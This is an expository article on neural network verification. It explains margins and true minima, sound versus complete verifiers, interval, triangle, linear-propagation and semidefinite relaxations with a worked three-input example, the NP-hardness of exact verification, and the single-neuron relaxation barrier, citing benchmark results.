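# Convex relaxation and approximate inference in neural network verification, and the limits set by hardness of approximation

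## What is being minimised, and what a verifier answers

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods that tries to prove statements about a trained network for every input in some set. A typical statement is that no small change to a given photograph alters the label the network assigns to it. Testing can refute this statement by finding one slightly changed photograph that gets a different label, but it cannot prove the statement because there are far too many such photographs to try them all. Verification tools, or verifiers, treat this as a minimisation problem. They define a function that is negative exactly where the statement fails, then try to bound its minimum over the set.

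Computing that smallest value exactly is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it quickly on every network unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. Practical tools therefore work with bounds. Many replace the true problem with an easier convex one (convex relaxation), and another line of work estimates the minimum with probabilistic inference. Theorems about how good such bounds can get in the worst case are discouraging. Interpreting them correctly requires being precise about what the minimum is and what a verifier's answer means.

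### From a specification to a minimum

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed function to the result. The most common such function today is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(u) = max(0, u) (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, 2025). A ReLU with a positive input is active and passes the input on unchanged; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Without the ReLUs, the layers would reduce to a single linear formula plus a constant, whose minimum over a box can be found by inspection. The ReLUs make the network piecewise linear, and its minimum can lie on any of the pieces.

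The input set is usually a box around a data point. For an image a and a radius ε, the box contains every x whose coordinates are each within ε of the corresponding coordinate of a. If a pixel has brightness 0.5 and ε is 0.1, that pixel may take any value from 0.4 to 0.6, regardless of the values of the other pixels.

Suppose now that the network has two outputs, a score s1 for "stop sign" and a score s2 for "speed limit", that it picks the class with the higher score, and that it correctly picks "stop sign" at a. Define the margin f(x) = s1(x) − s2(x). Wherever f is negative the class has changed. So "no input in the box changes the class" means that f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the box, and that is the same as saying that the smallest value of f over the box is at least 0. Call this smallest value the true minimum:

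p* = min f(x), over all x in the box.

The property holds when p* ≥ 0. (This counts a tie between the scores as no change. Some authors ask for a strictly positive margin, which makes a difference only when p* is exactly 0.)

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) handles a wide range of properties by adding the specification to the network as extra layers. If the property requires a weighted sum c·y of the outputs to be at least b, the added layer has weights c and bias −b, and the verifier needs to find only the sign of the minimum of a network with a single output. ANDs and ORs of such inequalities become max-pooling units. With ten classes there are nine margins to keep non-negative, one per wrong class, and *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) treats each as a separate minimisation.

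The property does not have to concern labels. An early test case was a set of 45 networks, with 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property was that the score for the advisory "clear of conflict" never exceeds 1500 if the intruding aircraft is distant and much slower. Here f(x) is 1500 minus that score, and the box is a range of distances, angles and speeds. Some papers maximise instead of minimising, which only flips the signs.

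### Proven, refuted, unknown

A verifier rarely needs p* itself, only its sign, and it can approach p* from two sides.

An upper bound on p* is easy to compute, because p* is the minimum of f over the box and so f(x) ≥ p* for any x in the box. An attack searches for an input where f is low, typically by gradient descent, and the lowest value it finds is an upper bound on p*. If that value is negative, the property is false and the input is a counterexample. A lower bound L ≤ p* is harder to compute because it has to be justified for the whole box at once, but if L ≥ 0, the property is true.

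In the remaining case, the lower bound is negative and the best upper bound is positive, so the property is not yet proved or disproved. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) describes the standard next step, which is to divide the problem into smaller ones, bound each separately, and discard any whose lower bound is positive. If time runs out before the property is settled, the verdict is "unknown". As Li and colleagues point out, a failure to certify can mean that the network is not robust or that the bound was too loose, and the user cannot tell which from the failure alone.

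The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition scores tools by these outcomes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list the scores in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*: 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, 0 for "unknown" or a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong answer. In the competition's file format the specification describes the counterexample, so "unsat" means that no counterexample exists and the property holds. The organisers check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it. Since 2026 the input has to lie in the allowed set with no numerical tolerance, because enlarging the set even slightly changes the problem and may change the answer. A claimed proof can't be checked so simply. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to demonstrate it.

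### Sound, complete, tight, guaranteed

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proven, and complete if, given enough time, it decides every instance. Usage varies a little. The preprint *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) requires only that a complete algorithm always recognise a true property.

A program that prints "unknown" on every instance is sound, but it is useless and far from complete. A verifier built on a relaxation is also sound but incomplete. Its lower bound is valid, but it can fall below zero when p* does not, and then the verifier fails to certify a robust network. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes such verifiers as trading effectiveness for speed. A tool that runs an attack and reports "proven" whenever the attack finds nothing is unsound,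 because its estimate is an upper bound on p*, even though it may be very close or equal to p*.

Tightness describes how far the lower bound lies below p* on one instance. Completeness does not require a tight bound. Bunel and colleagues note that a procedure that only has to decide the verdict can discard any part of the box once the lower bound for that part exceeds 0. If the true minimum is 5, a complete verifier may therefore stop with a bound of 0.01 and still be correct.

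Under an approximation guarantee, the answer lies within a stated distance or ratio of p* on every network and every box. Tight bounds on a thousand test networks do not establish such a guarantee. A verifier that has one can still be incomplete. For example, if a method always returns a lower bound within 0.1 of the true minimum, and the true minimum is 0.05, the bound may be −0.05 and the verdict "unknown".

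These are properties of the algorithms, and the software that implements them can have bugs. At the 2023 competition, the tool Marabou reported 100% verification on a set of vision transformer problems for which no participant had a counterexample. This claim later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) responded with *SoundnessBench*, for which they trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples that common attacks miss. A verifier that reports "proven" on a problem with a planted counterexample is certainly wrong, and the test exposed bugs in Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, the last of which won the 2026 competition.

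### An example with three inputs

A function small enough to minimise by hand helps to keep these notions apart. Let

f(x) = 2.5 − |x1 − x2| − |x1 − x3| − |x2 − x3|,

on the box where each of the three inputs runs from 0 to 1. This is a ReLU network, because |u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u): for positive u only the first term is active, for negative u only the second. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, writes max(x1, x2) with ReLUs in a similar way. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so the network has one hidden layer of six neurons, and its output neuron gives each of them weight −1 and adds a bias of 2.5.

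The function f is a constant minus a sum of absolute values. Absolute values are convex, and so is their sum, so f is concave. Along any line segment, a concave function never falls below the straight line joining its values at the two ends, so its minimum on the segment is at one of the ends. From any point in the box, we can therefore move x1 to either 0 or 1 without increasing f. Doing the same with x2 and then x3 brings us to a corner where f is no larger than at the starting point, so some corner attains the minimum over the box.

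There are eight corners. At (0,0,0) and (1,1,1) all differences vanish and f = 2.5. At each of the other six, one input differs from the two that agree, so two of the three absolute values are 1 and the third is 0, and f = 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. Hence p* = 0.5 and the property holds. (Other points tie with the corners: (1, 0, 0.3) also gives 0.5.)

An attack that stops at (0.2, 0.4, 0.9) returns 1.1, a correct upper bound on the minimum that does not prove the property. A crude lower bound is just as easy to get. No single difference exceeds 1, so f ≥ 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. This bound is also valid, but it leaves a true property undecided because it allows all three differences to equal 1 at once, which is impossible for three numbers between 0 and 1.

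Checking every corner does not scale. A 28-by-28 greyscale image has 784 pixels, so its box has 2^784 corners, about 10^236. Trained networks are also generally not concave, so the minimum may not be at a corner. For example, ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) is ½ at both ends of the interval from 0 to 1, but 0 at x = ½.

### How hard the exact minimum is

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by how the work of answering them grows with the size of the input. P is the class of questions that some algorithm always answers in polynomial time, which we call "efficient" here. NP is the class of questions where every "yes" has a short certificate that an efficient algorithm can check. "Does the box contain an input with f(x) < 0?" is in NP. The opposite question, "is p* ≥ 0?", is in coNP, where every "no" has such a certificate. As in the competition rules, a violated property has a counterexample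 that can be checked, but nobody knows a kind of short certificate that exists for every true property.

A reduction is an efficient translation of each instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer, so that a fast algorithm for B would give one for A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also lies in NP. For networks, the starting point is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "v1 or v2 or v3", is true. Each variable becomes an input with value 0 or 1. The example clause becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − v1 − v2 − v3), which is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 otherwise. A negated variable enters as 1 − v. A last neuron adds up the values of the m clauses, and its output can reach m only if the formula is satisfiable.

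*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used this construction to show that exact verification of ReLU networks, meaning deciding whether a violating input exists, is NP-complete. The proof had gaps, which *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired. The component meant to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1 allowed every value in between, and nothing bounded the number of digits in the certificate. Sälzer and Lange instead use the list of active ReLUs as the certificate. Once that list is fixed, the network is linear and the remaining problem is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. They also show that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. These results do not rule out good approximation. The knapsack problem, packing the most valuable load under a weight limit, is also NP-hard, but efficient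 algorithms get within 1% of the best load's value, or within any other percentage fixed in advance.

Whether approximation works as well for verification depends on how one measures the error. An approximation factor is the worst-case ratio between an algorithm's answer and the true value, and an additive error is the worst-case absolute difference. If an algorithm returns 0.4 on the three-input example, the ratio of true value to answer is 1.25 and the difference is 0.1. Lowering the output bias from 2.5 to 2 reduces the minimum to 0. An answer of −0.1 is still off by 0.1, but no finite approximation factor allows it, because only 0 is within a fixed ratio of 0. With a bias of 1.5, the minimum is −0.5. An answer required to be at least half the true value must then be at least −0.25, which is above the minimum and so is not a lower bound.

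Any algorithm with a factor guarantee on the raw margin, even a weak one, would also solve exact verification. Suppose an algorithm always returned a lower bound on p*, and this bound was at least a thousandth of p* whenever p* was non-negative. The bound would then be non-negative exactly when p* is, which is when the property holds, so the algorithm would decide every instance.

Adding a constant to the output doesn't change the additive error, but rescaling the output does. Multiplying the output layer by 1000 makes every error 1000 times larger without changing any verdict. Additive error is therefore meaningful only when the output range is fixed, say to [0,1]. An algorithm that ignores the network and always answers 1/2 is then off by at most 1/2, so a useful approximation algorithm must guarantee an error below 1/2.

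## How convex relaxations make the minimisation solvable

The lower bound of −0.5 in the three-input example came from letting all three differences equal 1 at once, which no actual input can produce. Every relaxation likewise minimises over a set that is larger than the true one but easier to handle.

Each input x in the box determines a list of the numbers that the network computes from it: the input z and output y of every ReLU, and the final output. Let S be the set of these lists for all x in the box. The true minimum p* is the smallest final output in S. A relaxation minimises the final output over a larger set R that contains S. This minimum is a lower bound on p*, because the list that attains p* is in S and therefore also in R.

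The difference between p* and the relaxed bound is the relaxation gap. A useful R keeps this gap small and is easy to minimise over. Convexity helps with the second requirement. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. S is not convex, because the graph of a ReLU has a bend. When a linear function is minimised over a convex set, every local minimum is also a global minimum, so a descent method can't get stuck at a suboptimal one. The sets in this section also have short descriptions, which lets standard algorithms minimise over them in polynomial time.

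### Interval bounds

The cheapest relaxation keeps one interval per neuron and discards everything about how the neurons depend on each other. Suppose a neuron's input is z = b + Σ wi yi, and each yi lies somewhere in [li, ui]. The smallest possible z takes li wherever the weight is positive and ui wherever it is negative:

l = b + Σ(wi > 0) wi li + Σ(wi < 0) wi ui.

Swapping the roles of li and ui gives u, the largest possible value of z. The ReLU then turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)], and the calculation moves on to the next layer. One pass from input to output bounds every neuron and takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

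In the three-input example, each difference xi − xj lies in [−1, 1], so each of the six ReLUs outputs a value in [0, 1]. All six have weight −1 in the output, so the bound is 2.5 − 6 = −3.5. This is much worse than the crude bound of −0.5 because the interval method allows ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1) to both equal 1, although at least one of them is always 0.

### The triangle relaxation

The obvious repair is to keep track of how each ReLU's output depends on its input. Draw the graph of a ReLU for inputs z between l and u. If l is at least 0, the graph is the line y = z, and if u is at most 0, it is the line y = 0. Both are already convex, so nothing needs relaxing. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, has a bend in its graph, which runs from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then up to (u, u). The smallest convex region that contains this graph is the triangle with those three corners, and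 three inequalities describe it:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The third side of the triangle is the line through (l, 0) and (u, u). *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) credits this relaxation to a 2017 paper by Ehlers and shows that it is the best possible convex relaxation of a single ReLU. With a triangle for every unstable neuron, the constraints and the output we want to minimise are all linear, so the relaxed problem is a linear program that off-the-shelf solvers can handle.

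Consider what it does to the three-input example. Every ReLU there has l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper side of its triangle is y ≤ (z + 1)/2. For the pair x1 and x2, write d = x1 − x2. The two ReLUs receive d and −d, and their outputs can add up to at most

(d + 1)/2 + (−d + 1)/2 = 1.

The three pairs together contribute at most 3, so the bound is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. That is 3 better than the interval bound, but it still doesn't prove the property.

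Since d cancels, the relaxed problem attains its minimum of −0.5 at every point of the box, including the centre (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). At the centre, all differences are 0, so all six ReLUs output 0 and the real value of f is 2.5, its maximum. But the relaxation lets each ReLU output 1/2 on an input of 0. A minimiser of the relaxed problem can therefore be about as far from a real counterexample as any point in the box.

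The bounds l and u are usually harder to find than in the example. Interval bounds on the first layer are exact, because each first-layer input is a weighted sum of coordinates that vary independently over a box. For a neuron in the second layer, one can solve two linear programs to minimise and maximise its input z over the relaxation of the first layer. The resulting bounds define the second layer's triangles, which are used in the linear programs for the third layer, and so on. As Salman and colleagues point out, practical networks can have millions of neurons, so there may be millions of these linear programs to solve.

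Any valid l and u keep the verifier sound, including loose bounds that are quick to compute, but loose bounds make large triangles. At z = 0, where the real ReLU outputs 0, the triangle allows outputs up to −lu/(u − l). This is 1/2 for the range [−1, 1] and 1 for [−2, 2]. The area of the triangle is −lu/2, so it quadruples when both bounds double. A loose range can also make a stable neuron unstable. If a neuron's input always stays between 0.1 and 1, the ReLU passes it on unchanged. But if we have only proved that the input stays between −0.5 and 1.5, the triangle allows an output of up to 0.45 on an input of 0.1. The next layer's sub-problems use these inflated outputs and return wider ranges, which make the triangles in the layer after that larger, so slack from early layers tends to grow with depth.

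Solving for the best ranges is slow. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a verifier that solves linear programs to find every neuron's range. It averaged 75 seconds per image on a small fully connected digit classifier and about 36 minutes on a small convolutional one. It was too slow to run on most of the larger networks in the comparison.

### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation uses only one line above each ReLU and one line below it, so we can get a bound by substitution instead of using the solver.

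The upper line is the top side of the triangle. The methods differ in the lower line. Fast-Lin, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, introduced, makes it parallel to the upper one:

uz/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

CROWN and DeepPoly, published soon after, don't require the lines to be parallel. Any line y = αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU, so the slope α can be chosen separately for each neuron. When α is 0 or 1, the line is one of the two lower sides of the triangle.

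Given l and u for every hidden neuron, the bound comes from a backward pass through the network:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, Σ cj yj + b.
2. Replace each yj with a line in zj, the input of the same neuron. If cj is positive, a smaller yj makes the sum smaller, so use the lower line. If cj is negative, use the upper line. For a stable neuron, use zj or 0, which is exact. The new expression is never larger than the real output.
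3. Replace each zj with its formula in terms of the previous layer's outputs. The expression is now a weighted sum of those outputs, with new weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs are left. This gives numbers gi and h such that f(x) ≥ Σ gi xi + h for every x in the box.
5. Minimise this linear function over the box. For a box with centre a and radius ε, the minimum is Σ gi ai + h − ε Σ |gi|.

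The same procedure computes the ranges l and u. Starting the backward pass at a hidden neuron instead of at the output gives a lower bound on that neuron's input, and repeating the pass with the signs flipped gives an upper bound. The procedure works through the layers in order, so that the ranges each pass needs are already available.

The May 2026 tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* compares the backward pass to the one that computes gradients during training. Both apply a simple formula once at every node, and they take a similar amount of time. This makes it practical to bound many neurons, or many parts of the box, in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU).

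On the three-input example, all six ReLUs have weight −1, so step 2 uses only upper lines. Each pair contributes −(d + 1)/2 − (−d + 1)/2 = −1. The inputs cancel, all gi are 0, and the bound is h = 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, the same as from the linear program. In general linear propagation can't beat the triangle relaxation with the same ranges, because it uses a single lower line where the triangle has two sides. (That triangle is itself a limit for every method that relaxes one neuron at a time, which the next section takes up.)

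The choice of α can matter a lot when some weights are positive. For example, ReLU(x) − x/2 equals |x|/2, so its true minimum for x between −1 and 1 is 0. With the lower line αx, the backward pass gives (α − 1/2)x, whose minimum is −|α − 1/2|. Both α = 0 and α = 1 give a bound of −0.5, while α = 1/2 gives the exact minimum of 0. The best slope depends on the rest of the expression, so no fixed rule based only on one neuron's range can always find it.

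α-CROWN therefore treats the slopes as parameters to train. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes it as a loop that starts from interval bounds. Each round requires a full set of backward passes to recompute all the ranges, then moves the slopes along the gradient of the output bound and clips them to between 0 and 1. Every choice of slopes in that range gives a valid bound, so the user can stop the loop at any time without losing soundness. On the three-input example, training the slopes changes nothing because the calculation uses no lower line.

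Weng and colleagues used Fast-Lin to compute how far an input can move before its label could change. On small networks, it certified distances a third to a half of the exact ones found by Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues, and ran more than 10,000 times faster. On larger networks, its answers were usually within about 10% of those from linear programming, and it ran 33 to 14,000 times faster. It handled networks with over 10,000 neurons in tens of seconds on one processor core.

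Linear propagation has remained the basis of the strongest tools. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, combines it with splitting the problem into parts (branch and bound).

### Semidefinite relaxation

The triangle relaxation fails on the three-input example because it treats the three differences separately. Semidefinite relaxation constrains them jointly by adding variables for the products of the network's inputs and activations.

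It begins with an exact description of the ReLU that contains no bend. The output y equals ReLU(z) exactly when

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y(y − z) = 0.

The equation makes y either 0 or z, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. Likewise, an input x lies between l and u exactly when (x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, trace this formulation to a 2018 paper by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang. The constraints are all linear or quadratic, so verification becomes a quadratic program, but it is still not convex.

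Next, we collect the number 1, the inputs and the ReLU outputs in a vector v and form the matrix P = vvᵀ, whose entries are all the pairwise products. Each constraint is linear in these entries. For example, y(y − z) = 0 requires the entry for y² to equal a weighted sum of other entries, because z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. This "lifts" the problem from a vector to a matrix and leaves P = vvᵀ as the only nonlinear requirement. That requirement is equivalent to three conditions: the entry for 1·1 equals 1, P is positive semidefinite (symmetric, with no negative eigenvalue), and P has rank one. The first two define a convex set, but the rank condition is not convex, so the relaxation drops it. *(DNN)^2*, an August 2026 preprint by Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, describes this as an instance of Shor's relaxation, a general recipe for quadratic problems.

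A matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its entries are the dot products of some collection of vectors. If the matrix has rank one, these vectors all lie on one line and behave like ordinary numbers. Dropping the rank condition lets them point in different directions, so the relaxation replaces numbers with vectors and products with dot products.

For the three-input example, this is simplest if we first use the fact that some corner of the box attains the minimum. Write si = 2xi − 1, which is −1 or 1 at a corner. Then |xi − xj| = (1 − si sj)/2, because the product si sj is 1 if the two inputs agree and −1 if they differ. Substituting this gives

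f = 1 + (s1s2 + s1s3 + s2s3)/2 at every corner.

Dividing three points into two groups so that as many pairs as possible are separated is a small case of the maximum-cut problem, and minimising f over the corners is the same task. The semidefinite relaxation replaces s1, s2 and s3 with unit vectors v1, v2 and v3. The squared length of their sum can't be negative:

|v1 + v2 + v3|² = 3 + 2(v1·v2 + v1·v3 + v2·v3) ≥ 0.

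So the three dot products add up to at least −3/2, and f ≥ 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. Three vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to each other attain this bound. The bound is positive, so it proves the property, but it is below the true minimum of 0.5. For maximum cut in general, this relaxation has a proven approximation guarantee of 0.878, which comes up again in the section on restricted networks.

A verifier would not normally find this proof, because the argument about corners relies on f being concave, and trained networks generally aren't. Applying the same recipe directly to the six ReLUs gives a weaker bound. Let e be the unit vector that stands for the number 1, and let X1, X2 and X3 be the vectors for the inputs. The constraint xi(1 − xi) ≥ 0 becomes |Xi|² ≤ Xi·e, which confines Xi to a ball of diameter 1. For the first pair, let D = X1 − X2. The constraint y(y − z) = 0 places one ReLU's vector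 on the sphere that has the segment from 0 to D as a diameter. The ReLU's output is the component of this vector along e, so it is at most (D·e + |D|)/2. The other ReLU's output is at most (−D·e + |D|)/2. Their sum can be as large as |D|, the distance between X1 and X2. The distances between three points in a ball of diameter 1 add up to at most 3√3/2, about 2.60, which they reach when the points form the largest equilateral triangle that fits. The bound is therefore 2.5 − 2.60, or about −0.10.

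This closes most of the gap to zero that the triangle relaxation leaves, but it does not prove the property. Both bounds come from the same equilateral triangle, with sides of √3/2, or about 0.87. The ReLU formulation uses the length of each side, and the cut formulation uses the square of that length, 0.75. At a corner of the box, every real difference is 0, 1 or −1, so its absolute value equals its square. Both formulations are therefore exact before relaxation, but after relaxation the choice between them determines whether the verdict is "proven" or "unknown".

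The main obstacle to using semidefinite relaxation in practice is computing time. A network with n neurons needs a matrix with about n² entries, and Zhang and colleagues state that each iteration of a standard interior-point solver takes time on the order of n³. Boyer and colleagues timed the relaxation for box-shaped input sets on two fully connected digit classifiers, named 9x100 and 9x200 for their layers and neurons per layer. With one large matrix, it took an average of 6,717 seconds per image on the first network and 48,817 seconds (over 13 hours) on the second. Splitting the matrix into overlapping blocks, one for each pair of neighbouring layers, reduced these averages to 559 and 906 seconds. This block version certified 41 of 96 correctly classified images on the smaller network and 56 of 100 on the larger.

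These totals include up to nine separate problems per image, one for each wrong label. Boyer and colleagues merge them into one problem by adding a 0-or-1 variable for each wrong label, exactly one of which must be 1, and relaxing these variables along with the rest. This allowed them to add extra constraints. The merged version certified 71 of 100 images on the larger network, at 5,054 seconds each. On the smaller network it did worse than the block version, certifying only 25 of 96 images and taking over ten times as long. Its advantage is clearest with many labels. On a network for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it needed 2,091 seconds per image, while the block version took 72,136 seconds on the single image they tried.

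Other work tightens the relaxation itself. ReLU outputs y are never negative, and neither are the amounts y − z by which they exceed their inputs z, so products of these numbers can't be negative either. The standard semidefinite relaxation leaves out most of these sign constraints. Adding them all gives the doubly non-negative relaxation. Zhang and colleagues tested it on very small random networks with two inputs, and it matched the exact minimum in nearly every case. They consider it an open question whether this holds for larger, trained networks.

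A tighter formulation replaces the positive semidefinite matrices with completely positive ones, which are products BBᵀ where the matrix B has no negative entries. It is convex and has no relaxation gap, but convexity alone doesn't make it tractable, since even testing whether a given matrix is completely positive is NP-hard.

To make their relaxation faster, Zhang and colleagues write the matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. The number of variables then grows linearly with the size of the network instead of quadratically, but the problem is no longer convex. A solver may stop at a local minimum above the relaxed minimum, and this value can even lie above p*. It is a sound lower bound only if a separate certificate shows that the minimum is global. Their solver found the exact answer in 95% of queries on their smallest test network, and the certificate check never passed a wrong one.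 However, finding a certificate still requires solving a semidefinite program of the original size, so the full procedure does not yet scale.

### Semidefinite constraints inside bound propagation

Work since 2025 has combined the two approaches by using a semidefinite relaxation to derive better lines for linear propagation. It concerns inputs that range over a Euclidean ball instead of a box. The ball limits the sum of the squared changes to all pixels, so a large change to one pixel reduces how much the others can change.

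Linear propagation handles balls badly because it derives its lines from a separate range for each neuron, which amounts to enclosing the ball in a box. For a ball of radius ρ in n dimensions, the corners of that box are √n·ρ from the centre, which is 28ρ for an image with 784 pixels.

SDP-CROWN, the method of Chiu and colleagues, keeps the slopes from α-CROWN but recomputes the constant term so that the line has to be valid only on the ball. They derive the constant from a semidefinite relaxation, which they solve by hand to get a formula with one extra parameter per layer. For example, on the ball of radius 1 centred at 0, each input of −ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) ranges over [−1, 1], so ordinary propagation uses the upper lines and gets the lower bound −x1/2 − x2/2 − 1. The constant −1 is minus the sum of the absolute slopes. The new formula replaces that sum with the square root of the sum of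 the squared slopes, which raises the constant to about −0.71. In n dimensions this improves the constant by a factor of up to √n.

The SDP-CROWN experiments used networks with up to 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. On the largest, a classifier for small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 data set, α-CROWN certified 2.5% of 200 test images at 47 seconds per image, while SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% at 73 seconds per image. An attack showed that no sound verifier could certify more than 72.5%.

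However, these networks were favourable cases, because Chiu and colleagues had retrained all of them to have a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change as the input moves. On the same large network, just multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants together, which takes about a second, certified 47.5%.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by an overlapping team, addresses this limitation. A weight matrix turns a ball into an ellipsoid that is usually tilted with respect to the coordinate axes. SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipsoid in an axis-aligned one, which can be far too wide in the thin directions if the true ellipsoid is long and thin. The new method keeps the tilted shape. Doing this exactly would require a large semidefinite constraint at every step, which limits the largest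 eigenvalue of a dense matrix. The method instead limits a weighted row sum of absolute values, which is always at least as large as that eigenvalue and takes much less computation, especially for convolutional layers. It also optimises the slopes freely instead of taking them from α-CROWN.

The table gives the share of images each method certified and the average time per image, as Chiu and colleagues report them. Only the first network had Lipschitz regularisation. MNIST is a data set of handwritten digits.

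| Network and radius of the ball | Limit set by attack | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | New method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvLarge, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 72.5% | 2.5% (11 s) | 63.5% (39 s) | 66.5% (8 s) |
| CNN-small ADV, MNIST, 0.25 | 98.5% | 0% (2 s) | 33% (8 s) | 90.5% (4 s) |
| CNN-small NOR, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.5% | 5% (2 s) | 34.5% (7 s) | 51.5% (21 s) |
| CNN-A-Adv, CIFAR-10, 32/255 | 63.5% | 0.5% (3 s) | 9% (8 s) | 39.5% (25 s) |

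The new method adds only three percentage points on the first network, because the older enclosure was already nearly tight there, and between 17 and 57.5 points on the other three. A gap to the attack limit remains on all four networks, and it is 24 points on the two CIFAR-10 networks without regularisation. Branch and bound narrows the gap further, for example by raising the result on the last network from 39.5% to 49%.

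A full semidefinite relaxation may still be tighter where it can run, but the published figures conflict. On a small digit classifier, Chiu and colleagues reported that a full semidefinite verifier certified 53% of images in about 18 minutes each, against 32.5% in 2.5 seconds for SDP-CROWN. Their attack limit, the share of images that the network classified correctly and no attack changed, was 54%. The 2026 preprint reports using the same networks, radii and settings, but gives an attack limit of only 50.5%. A sound verifier can't certify more images than the attack limit, so either the two evaluations differ in some way or some of the full verifier's certificates are wrong. That verifier uses a low-rank factorisation like the one in *(DNN)^2*, so an uncertified local minimum could have produced wrong certificates.

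## Why relaxing one neuron at a time stays loose, and what joint relaxations cost

On the three-input example, the triangle relaxation returns −0.5 because its constraints leave out a fact about the network, and solving them faster or more accurately would not change the result. This section is about such limits on what one family of relaxations can express. They are separate from NP-hardness, which limits what any efficient algorithm can achieve, whichever relaxation it uses, and neither kind of limit implies the other. If P turned out to equal NP, exact verification would become efficient, but the triangle relaxation would be as loose as before.

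### The single-neuron barrier

Salman and colleagues described a template that covers most of the fast verifiers of their time. For each neuron with input z in the range [l, u], the template constrains the output y to lie between a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound on the activation function. Interval bounds, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly all fit the template, with different choices of the two bounds. The tightest choice is the largest convex lower bound and the smallest concave upper bound, which for a ReLU gives the triangle. So no method in the template can give tighter results than a linear program that has a triangle at every unstable neuron and uses the same kind of linear program to find every range.

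Some verifiers work with the dual problem instead. They assign a multiplier to each equation of the network, such as y = ReLU(z), then drop the equation as a constraint and add its violation, times the multiplier, to the objective. For any multipliers, the minimum of this new objective is a lower bound on p*, because the added terms are zero on real runs of the network. The verifier searches for the multipliers that give the highest bound. This method starts from the exact equations rather than the triangles, so it is not obvious that the barrier applies to it.

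Lagrangian duality doesn't tighten the bound beyond what relaxing each neuron separately can achieve. Salman and colleagues prove that, given the same ranges for the neurons' inputs, the best Lagrange multipliers yield exactly the same bound as the best such relaxation, for ReLUs and most other common activation functions. Once the multipliers are fixed, the problem splits into a small problem for each neuron, which is to minimise a linear function over the graph of its activation function. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the set's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, because every point in the hull is a weighted average of points in the set and so can't have a value below their lowest. For a ReLU, the hull is the triangle used in the relaxation.

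### Measuring the barrier

Salman and colleagues tested whether the best bound from relaxing one neuron at a time, the full triangle bound, is tight enough in practice. They computed it for a range of networks, which took about 100 million linear programs, a cluster of 1,000 machines and more than 22 CPU-years. They compared the results with those of a one-pass verifier by Wong and Kolter (closely related to Fast-Lin), an exact mixed-integer solver with a one-hour time limit, and a gradient descent attack.

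One experiment measured robust error, the share of test images for which some allowed change leads to a wrong label. An attack gives a lower bound on robust error, and a verifier gives an upper bound. The table shows some of the results for MNIST digit classifiers, where the radius is the largest allowed change to each pixel. The exact solver's entries are ranges where it ran out of time on some images.

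| Hidden layers, training and radius | Attack | Exact solver | Full triangle bound | One-pass verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 × 100, ordinary, 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| 2 × 100, on attacked images, 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| 1 × 500, on attacked images, 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 60.14% | 67.50% |
| 2 × 100, for certification, 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
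| 2 × 100, for certification, 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

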